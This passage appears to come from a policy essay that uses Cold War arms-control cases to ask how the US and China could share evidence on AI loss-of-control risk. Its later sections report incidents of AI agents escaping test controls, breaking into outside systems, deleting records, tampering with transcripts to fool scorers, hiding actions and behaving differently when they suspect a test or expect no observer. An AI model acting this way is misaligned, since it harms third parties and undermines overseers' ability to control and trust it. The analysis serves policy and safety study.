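Three months later a group of Americans with good connections in Washington flew to Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists them, including Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised the White House on science, and Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, came too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the record of the meeting, shows that the argument was better received there than at Glassboro.

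This time the Americans proposed from the start to limit offence and defence together. Millionshchikov said he was very satisfied with the shift, and the engineer Alexander Shchukin called it interesting and hopeful. The Americans could also point to evidence that the action and reaction McNamara had predicted was now under way. George Rathjens, one of the American scientists, acknowledged to the Soviets that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences, and was perhaps overreacting.

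Wiesner could offer evidence of his sincerity that McNamara couldn't. He and a colleague, Jack Ruina, had given the American government the same advice, and Wiesner had attacked the American ABM decision in *Look* magazine. If he had only wanted to hold the Soviet Union back, he would have had no reason to oppose the American system as well.

Even so, the Soviet scientists didn't promise to take the idea to their leaders. One of them called the absence of full trust the main obstacle, and several kept bringing up Vietnam. Millionshchikov said that if he recommended the idea to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student, on questions he couldn't yet answer.

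President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two small defended sites, and an interim agreement signed with it froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles. The Soviet Union had accepted limits on defence, and the United States had agreed to link them to limits on offensive missiles, as Kosygin had asked.

### Persuasion, parity or a bargain?

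Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives the best-known account of the treaty as a success of persuasion. He credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised authority and shared beliefs about cause and effect. In his account, American experts developed the theory of arms control, their government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty embodied them. He contrasts this with structural realism, which explains states' behaviour by the distribution of power among them.

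Some of the scientists agree with him. Von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, helped to persuade their government after the 1964 talks. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* reports that Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, the Soviet physicist Velikhov (1989) claims that scientists persuaded the Soviet leadership to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. All of these accounts come from scientists describing the influence of scientists, and none of them can show what convinced the Politburo.

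*Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016) reproduces a 1968 American broadcast script whose writer took a more sceptical view, arguing that Moscow would never have agreed to missile talks unless it believed it had caught up with the United States. Cost may have been another motive, since Kosygin told Wilson that ABM systems were very costly and that he didn't want to develop them. Self-interested bargaining would also explain the treaty. Once the Americans were building defences, the Soviet Union could give up most of its own system to stop one that might turn out better. The Soviet government could have signed on those terms and still believed that defence was moral.

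Parity more easily explains why Moscow agreed to talk than why the talks ended with limits on missile defences, which Moscow had at first defended. The two explanations may also depend on each other. While the United States was ahead, its argument against defences was also a bid to keep its lead. When the lead shrank, the argument no longer served that purpose and became easier to believe. On this reading, the Americans' apparent motive changed between 1964 and 1972, though their evidence hardly did.

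The two sides swapped roles in the 1980s, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. After President Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based missile shield in March 1983, Evgeny Velikhov formed a committee of Soviet scientists to make the same argument to the Americans that the Americans had made to them in the 1960s. The committee published a book in 1986 arguing that much cheaper countermeasures could defeat the shield, and took its descriptions of the weapons from American publications. Von Hippel, who sympathised with the effort, judges that it had a negligible direct effect on the American debate. The Soviet Union obviously stood to gain if the United States dropped the project, as the United States had stood to gain from persuading the Soviet Union in 1967.

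Von Hippel reports that the committee influenced its own government, helping to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, not to build a rival shield. So in both decades, the scientists who most plausibly changed a government's mind were on its own side.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, *Science* published the TTAPS study, named after its authors Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. Some of them had studied how dust storms cool the surface of Mars, and they applied the same physics to nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities and dust from ground explosions would block the sun. In the study's main scenario, sunlight in the northern mid-latitudes fell by over 95 percent for more than a week, and temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months.

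If the nuclear winter hypothesis was right, a country that launched a large nuclear attack would ruin its own harvests even if its victim never fired back. Of the three Cold War dangers, nuclear winter most resembles a loss of control over AI, because the harm would also reach whoever caused it and because the warning rested on models of something that had never happened.

The senders of the nuclear winter warning were independent scientists, and their audience included their own government. The National Security Archive (2022) records that the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency was briefing officials on "atmospheric trauma" by February 1984, and that Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". He didn't change his weapons programme because of it. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's report to Congress (1985), discusses the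 policy implications of nuclear winter under headings such as deterrence, the modernisation of the arsenal and missile defence, all of which his department was already pursuing.

Soviet scientists took up the nuclear winter theory within months. Vladimir Aleksandrov of the Academy's Computing Center ran climate models, and he came to Washington with Velikhov for Senator Edward Kennedy's hearing on the subject. The press widely reported the Soviet results as independent confirmation.

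The CIA's interagency assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) found that Soviet research on nuclear winter came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. The Soviet team used early, greatly simplified American models that exaggerated the smoke, and it consistently got more severe results than Western groups. Its scientists admitted errors privately while repeating the official line in public. The analysts concluded that Moscow was mainly running a propaganda campaign, using foreign scientists to convince Western publics that the American arsenal was too large. They added that the work gave Soviet scientists access to American computers and expertise.

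A second study adds much more evidence if it is independent of the first. In the running example, one alarm from the 80/20 test leaves the receiver's estimate at 0.31, and a second alarm from an independent test of the same quality would raise it to 0.64. If the second team used the first team's model and data, its alarm would add almost nothing.

Von Hippel, who worked with the Soviet scientists and liked them, partly agrees with the analysts. He writes that the Soviet studies did more to spread concern internationally than to explain the phenomenon, and blames this in part on limited computers. But a state can exploit a theory for propaganda whether the theory is true or false, and the intelligence analysts took no position on the science. They also conceded that they didn't know what Soviet leaders privately believed. Goure's *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985),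 a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, relied entirely on open Soviet sources. These could show how Moscow used the theory, but little about whether its leaders feared it.

The assessment predicted that the research alone would not change Soviet nuclear policy, because the evidence wasn't yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States had changed its own strategic programmes in response. It also suggested that if Soviet civil defence officials began to stockpile food for about a year instead of a shorter emergency, that might be an early sign that the theory was affecting decisions.

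Americans also suspected one another of political motives. Carl Sagan had described the nuclear winter findings in *Parade*, a mass-circulation magazine, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) complained that the study's release fit "disguised political purposes" better than honest inquiry.

### What Gorbachev said, and what later models found

In an interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000, Gorbachev said that models by Russian and American scientists had shown that a nuclear war would bring a winter extremely destructive to life on Earth, and that knowing this had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. Under him, the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 abolishing intermediate-range missiles and another in 1991 making large cuts to long-range weapons.

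Gorbachev's remark is the strongest evidence that nuclear winter influenced a government, but he made it some fifteen years later, while explaining his own greatest achievement. He had other reasons to cut weapons. The Soviet economy was failing, and the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 had shown him what radioactive contamination does even without a war. His later account would read much the same if nuclear winter had only given him a public reason for a policy he already wanted.

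By then the science had become less certain. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a more realistic model, which better accounted for the oceans, produced a much milder and shorter cooling. Critics began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found, using a modern climate model, that smoke from a large war would rise high enough to cool the planet for years. In 2018 a Los Alamos National Laboratory team led by Jon Reisner concluded that a regional war between India and Pakistan would loft too little soot to have a comparable effect. The disagreement is largely about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, which American intelligence had already identified as the key variable in 1984.

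*Nuclear winter*, an early RAND Corporation paper, predicted that further study would both confirm and contradict the original findings without necessarily settling the matter, and that politics might get in the way of sober thinking about policy. A warning about losing control of AI could easily follow the same course.

A disputed finding moves a rational receiver less. Suppose the receiver at first trusts the alarming study as much as it would the 80/20 test, but critics then persuade it that such a study would have raised the alarm 40 percent of the time even if the danger were manageable. Its estimate of the risk falls from 0.31 to 0.18, and it goes back to racing. If a sender overstates its first result, a later correction can therefore undo the slowdown.

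Even the milder forecasts were very bad, and a receiver that fears an enormous loss will act on a small probability. The National Security Archive notes that a 1988 American interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production. A Soviet leader who doubted the worst case could have found that alarming enough to act.

A receiver who believes the warning may also react in ways the sender did not want. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* described a yearlong study for the Pentagon in 1985, which warned that nuclear winter might make planners more inclined to attack enemy command centres, since this would take far fewer warheads than an attack on missile forces. A government that accepted a warning about one kind of AI system might likewise look for another route to the same capability.

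### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the third case, the United States publicized its own safeguards without asking its rival to stop anything. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American safeguards in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of them and consider adopting similar ones.

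The American motive was easy to understand. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, while locks on Soviet weapons would not have reduced the Soviet arsenal. The United States had also put the locks on its own weapons first, and its message was almost entirely about this remedy.

The Soviet Union developed its own controls, and in 1971 the two governments agreed that each would maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much the American example influenced Soviet engineers, because the Communist Party had long insisted on tight political control over its officers and would have wanted a way to stop a rogue commander regardless of what McNaughton had said.

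Washington was less willing to share nuclear safety and security technology in some later cases. *Keep your enemies safer*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares cases in which the United States shared this technology with cases in which it held back. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American laboratories worked closely with their Russian counterparts to secure warheads and nuclear material. In the 1990s China showed interest in American locks for nuclear weapons, but the United States did not supply them. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that, since 2001, Washington had spent almost $100 million on equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its weapons, but had not handed over the locks. American lawyers worried that supplying them could breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a secret switch that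 would disable the weapon.

Any government offered a rival's safety software for its most advanced AI would have the same suspicion. The more deeply a safeguard is built into a system, the more the recipient has to trust its maker.

Ding attributes the differences to the technology as well as the politics. A government can convey a simple safety idea in a speech, but a complex device requires know-how that people pass on in person. Ding argues that this is possible only where scientists in the two countries already have strong working relationships, which let them judge what they can reveal without giving away weapon designs and make them more likely to believe each other.

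China's experience fits Ding's argument, but it also fits a political explanation. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes a China that came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn from the United States. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the 1990s. The contacts collapsed in 1999 after American allegations of Chinese espionage, before the kind of relationship Ding has in mind had much time to form. Because politics had cut the scientific ties, it is difficult to tell whether politics or the lack of such a relationship prevented further sharing.

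More recently, strategic competition has also derailed official engagement between the two countries on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. Experts still met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026, at a training centre that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

Sharing locks also carries a strategic risk, because a state that can rely on them may feel safe keeping its weapons assembled, spread out and ready to fire. Similarly, a mediocre AI safety tool can lead a cautious rival to resume racing.

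### What the cases have in common

Persuasion worked best where the receiving government had its own scientists who could check the argument. Kosygin dismissed a summit presentation by the American defence secretary, while Millionshchikov and Artsimovich reportedly helped turn the same argument into Soviet policy over several years. The two scientists could answer the questions that Soviet generals would ask, which Dobrynin had said a diplomat couldn't do. The process also took eight years, from Foster's lunch with Dobrynin to the ABM Treaty, and a race to build advanced AI might not last that long.

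Receivers also looked at what the sender did with its own weapons. Kosygin listened to McNamara but also considered how many missiles the United States had. The intelligence analysts expected Soviet leaders to discount nuclear winter for as long as American weapons programmes took no account of it. The case for the locks was the most credible because the United States had already installed them on its own weapons. The theory of costly signals predicts this pattern, though Johnson's restraint on missile defence in 1967 was brief and did not visibly influence Kosygin.

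Von Hippel's history of the nuclear test-ban talks shows that it also matters who takes the measurements. In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists agreed on a network of monitoring stations that could detect secret tests. As soon as the diplomats met that autumn, the Americans produced new data suggesting that the network would have to be larger, and asked whether a country could muffle an explosion in a big underground hole. The Soviets found it hard to believe that the United States would change its position for scientific reasons alone.

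In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group install seismic stations around the main Soviet test site. Within two months of the agreement, American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the site. Von Hippel thinks the project had more political effect than Gorbachev's unilateral halt to testing, because it showed that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its own soil. The arrangement comes closer to the commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model than anything in the three main cases, because the Soviet Union couldn't alter what the American instruments recorded. McNamara, the nuclear winter modellers and McNaughton never chose a test in advance and bound themselves to report its result, so their cases are better evidence about talk and disclosure between rivals than about Bayesian persuasion in the strict sense.

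Three cases can't show how often such attempts succeed. They are famous partly because something came of them, and few memoirs record warnings that a rival ignored. A writer who picks well-known successes is like a sender who shows one alarm out of many. All three cases also centre on the same two countries, which had mostly stopped trading with each other and had roughly equal arsenals by the end. The most direct testimony comes from participants, and each outcome has at least one good explanation that doesn't involve persuasion.

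The largest difference from AI is what the receiver already believed. Kosygin already knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what they did to cities, and hundreds of tests had shown that newer bombs were far more powerful. The Americans only had to persuade him about how missile defences would affect the arms race. Loss of control over advanced AI is still partly a forecast. Tests can show a system resisting correction in a contrived setting, but no government has experienced the outcome that the warnings describe. A sender therefore has to convince a rival that the danger is real, and the rival may doubt every step of the argument. Nuclear winter is the nearest Cold War equivalent, and scientists still disagreed about the size of that danger more than thirty years later.

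## Shared AI tests, research and incident reports as evidence

The Cold War warnings about missile defence and nuclear winter described things that had not yet happened. Warnings about AI have had slightly more evidence behind them since the summer of 2026, when two American companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had gone beyond their tests and acted against real computer systems. These failures were minor compared with a permanent loss of control, but a worried state can show its rival these incidents as well as forecasts.

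How much a rival should trust shared AI tests, research and incident reports depends on who designed the test, who could have suppressed the result, whether the rival can repeat the test, and what the sender lost by publishing.

### Tests of the other side's models

The best-known American government test of Chinese AI came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the U.S. Commerce Department. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with American ones, and was not about loss of control. When testers used a common method for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying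 on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

These results may well be right, and anyone can check them because DeepSeek lets the public download its models. But an American government that cared only about selling American AI would have run the same comparison and announced it in the same way. Washington gave up nothing by publishing the comparison, which looks like competition. Even a Chinese official who accepted every figure would learn about misuse by criminals, not about whether advanced AI resists correction.

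Two Chinese studies come closer to the danger. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told a model from the American company Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba to copy themselves. Meta's succeeded in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. The result reflected worse on the Chinese model than on the American one, and since both models are free to download, a laboratory in either country can repeat the experiment. The finding is fairly narrow, because the models had been told to copy themselves and no one was trying to stop them.

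In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research, and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached a red zone. That result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but the zone definitions may still be useful. If an American sender showed that a system had crossed the laboratory's own red line, it would not have to persuade Chinese experts that the line was in the right place.

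National AI safety institutes have also run tests together. The United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several others founded a network of these institutes in November 2024, without China. In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested a downloadable Meta model, mainly to see whether different teams could get comparable results. This matters for Bayesian persuasion because both sides must agree on a test's error rates, and two governments are unlikely to do so without running the same test on the same model. Washington and Beijing could also begin with a downloadable model so that neither would have to reveal its best system, though they would learn more about the test than about the danger from AI.

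### Three admissions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In a September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic described four occasions when its Claude models had entered outside systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations.

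The table compares the three. The numbers of OpenAI agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The British figures come from AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public admission | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Extent | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack | Four incidents in seven test runs, each run with a single agent | 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts |
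| How agents reached the internet | They broke through the controls | A misconfiguration left it open | AISI allowed it |
| Harm | Agents took some private data | Agents took data from real companies, and one deleted records | None known |

Besides the break-in, OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI had also run the tests without the safeguards it gives its customers. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that some of the same kinds of cheating had become more common as training went on.

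Anthropic took back part of its first account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The July account was better for Anthropic's reputation, which is a reason to take the later one seriously.

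Anthropic also reported how much it had searched to find its incidents. This matters because a single alarm barely changes a rival's estimate of the risk if the rival can't tell whether the sender ran one test or ten. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and reported three incidents. It found a fourth in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders can't check that search, but they at least know its reported size.

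The count for the industry is less clear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. In November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also admitted that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients.

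### What an incident proves

OpenAI is very unlikely to have invented the July intrusion, because Hugging Face, the victim, had reported it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. That report also meant OpenAI couldn't have kept the whole affair quiet, so its decision to admit the intrusion is less impressive.

It is harder to settle whether the incidents show that loss of control is a real danger. In the running example, evidence brings the rival to its threshold only if that evidence is at least 3.9 times as likely when the danger is real as when the danger is manageable. Agents might well break out of badly secured tests in either case. Suppose the chance of at least one such incident in a year is 95 percent if the danger is real and 60 percent if it is manageable. A report of an incident that everyone accepts as true then raises the rival's estimate only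 from 0.10 to 0.15.

The details therefore matter more than the headline, and they point both ways. OpenAI found afterwards that its ordinary customer safeguards could cut the models' tendency to attack the test infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both suggest that ordinary precautions contain the problem. But Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning that misbehaviour this severe was possible. When its researchers replayed the worst case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. To move a rival from 0.15 to 0.30, details like these would together have to be about 2.4 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. I doubt that anyone can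 estimate that ratio reliably, so two honest readers of the same report could end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

People can also agree about what happened in an incident and still favour different policies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the United Nations Security Council in September that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Delangue concluded that the bigger risk is a few companies and countries controlling AI. A Chinese official could accept everything OpenAI admitted and want more open models rather than a slowdown.

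### Outsiders inside the laboratories

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the intrusion on its premises. It gave them six days and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and did not pay them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but it had agreed beforehand that they could describe the terms of the work. Readers can learn from a statement at the top of the report whether OpenAI removed anything important without this being noted in the text. This helps when a sender may be hiding something, because readers who know that a gap exists can allow for it.

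The terms gave OpenAI considerable control over what was investigated, though less over the findings. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI limited the scope to 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed out what the company still had not disclosed.

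Anthropic offered METR broader terms: an initial eight weeks, transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and permission for its employees to share confidential information. METR wants more than any company had granted by August. According to The Decoder, it thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

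Wijk and colleagues also found in the OpenAI inquiry that the agents themselves aimed to alter their transcripts, apparently to fool the test's automatic scorer, and that they had disguised some of what they did in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. The persuasion models leave out this problem because they assume that only the sender might tamper with the evidence. Although the tampering was on a small scale, a government that shared such records would have to convince its rival that neither it nor the AI had edited them.

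All of these evaluators are American, which limits their ability to persuade a sceptic in Beijing. The seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 persuaded people because they came from the rival country. Nothing similar exists for AI, and a laboratory guarding its most valuable models would probably resist evaluators from a rival country more than the Soviet military resisted seismometers.

### What disclosure cost

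Along with its admission, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It spoke of "significant cost and delays". A company that thought the danger trivial would have had less reason to do this, though it would still have needed to fix its security.

The political damage from the disclosure is harder to measure. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the intrusion as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had written it before anyone outside knew about the intrusion.

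Disclosure can also benefit the company that discloses. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that Anthropic wanted to show it was as "cool" as OpenAI, with three break-ins to its rival's one. The joke has a point, because breaking into real companies shows that a model is capable, and both firms sell capability. Both also want testing and verification rules that, as Roytburg notes, a few well-funded companies could meet most easily. Anthropic used its September report to support a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing AI development. A suspicious reader will see both a warning and a sales pitch in the report and can't easily tell which motivated it.

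AISI had less to gain from exaggerating the risk. Britain isn't in the race for the most advanced models, and the institute sells nothing. It was also admitting its own mistake, having given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Its job is to find dangers, so it does gain a little whenever it finds one, but if it had wanted only to frighten people, it would have picked an incident that made someone else look careless.

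Neither government made any of the three disclosures, so they show little about what Washington would give up.

### When the model suspects a test

Incidents have one advantage over evaluations, because a system on the real internet can't adjust its behaviour for examiners unless it wrongly thinks it is being tested. Recent models often do consider that they might be in a test. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29 percent of transcripts.

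A system may consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior. But suppose that a dangerous system suspects a test 29 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does. The 80/20 test would then catch real danger 57 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. A clear result should lower the rival's estimate from 0.10 to 0.06, instead of 0.03. If false alarms are as common as before, an alarm raises the estimate to 0.24 instead of 0.31, and the rival keeps racing.

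Repeating a test helps if the AI system suspects on only some runs that it is being tested, but not if it suspects this every time. More capable systems may be better at spotting tests.

A test can also err in the opposite direction, because a model may do something harmful when it believes the scenario is fictional. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so those results may be false alarms. If such behavior raised the 80/20 test's false alarm rate from 20 to 30 percent, an alarm would raise the rival's estimate only to 0.23.

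AISI has run into both problems. In the technical report that Willison quotes, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model in its July incident had recognised that it was acting against real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, examines why Mythos 5 made the most serious of these attempts. In earlier work on whether models would continue sabotage already under way, AISI found that Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. It advised caution about such results because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

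A model's answers can depend on who it expects to read them. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that its actions might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the reply.

This uncertainty is awkward for a sender that wants to raise its rival's estimate. If a joint test finds nothing, the sender can say that the model knew it was being tested, and this may be true. But if the sender counts alarms as proof and explains away every clear result, the test can only support its case, and the rival should learn nothing from it. The honest approach is to agree beforehand how much a clear result will count. With the numbers above, both sides would accept 0.06 as the estimate after a clear result.

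### Research that a rival can use

Published research is valuable as evidence because a rival can test it independently. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis, and AISI publishes many of its testing tools. A Chinese laboratory can read that transcript and apply the replay method to its own agents, but it can't rerun Mythos 5 without access to the model. OpenAI has said little that would let outsiders reproduce its main model's behaviour, and it doesn't give them access to the model. The companies also keep the training data, most of the transcripts and the internal monitoring systems private, for both commercial and security reasons.

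OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Chinese companies make some of the strongest open models, so their engineers will be among the first to know whether the prediction is right. If their own agents start to cooperate without permission and get around controls, the engineers will have evidence that doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

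According to the same report, ordinary safeguards reduced attacks more than a hundredfold in one test. A rival that mistook this result for a general measure of safety would feel free to race, however serious it thought the incident was.

Proposals for what rivals should share tend to start with the least sensitive material. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* favours research on ways to verify agreements and on shared protocols, which reveal less about how to build powerful systems. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* selects subjects where the two countries already have significant common ground. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details.

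Starting with subjects on which both sides already agree makes sense if the aim is to keep talks going, but evidence on those subjects is least able to change beliefs. Shared testing protocols are the exception, because they would let both governments interpret a later test result the same way, even though the protocols themselves don't show how likely the danger is.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

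American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without another official session. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says past efforts turned into airings of grievances or fell apart over unrelated disputes.

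The two governments agreed in May 2026 to try again. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they kept chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week both governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely, except that the American one says "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

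Trump was less enthusiastic in public. On the morning of the summit he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a 10 November speech in which Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary had not listed those subjects.

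Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the summit. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

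That agreement extends one from 2024 about nuclear weapons. It covers what armies allow AI to do, whereas the incidents of 2026 began in laboratories, with systems that did more than anyone had allowed. It also gives neither side a way to check on the other. Neither Xiong nor AsiaOne mentions the incident channel or says whether the dialogue session due by November took place.

According to EconoTimes, the public material on the channel does not yet specify who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

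The alert threshold matters for persuasion as much as for crisis management, because choosing it amounts to designing a test. The chances in this table are illustrative, for one year and a rival that starts at 0.10:

| What triggers an alert | Chance if danger real | Chance if manageable | Rival's estimate after an alert | Estimate after a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent that escapes a test | 95% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
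| An escape that the developer struggles to stop | 80% | 20% | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Deaths or damage on a large scale | 20% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.08 |

With the lowest threshold, alerts come in most years and change nobody's mind. The highest threshold produces a convincing alert, but only after a disaster, and until then the absence of an alert gives almost no reassurance. The middle threshold works best here, but it is the hardest to define because two governments would read a phrase like "struggles to stop" differently.

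The Kill Switch bill would require companies to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only outside "structured testing". The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all began in tests, so a channel that used the bill's wording might have carried no reports of them.

A government can also share only what it knows. The two companies found their own incidents, and a British agency found the third in an American model. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote the Singaporean researcher Manoj Harjani, who sees the private sector's absence as a key gap and wonders whether the two sides would use the channel effectively. Earlier lines of communication give some reason for doubt. U.S. officials couldn't reach their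 Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

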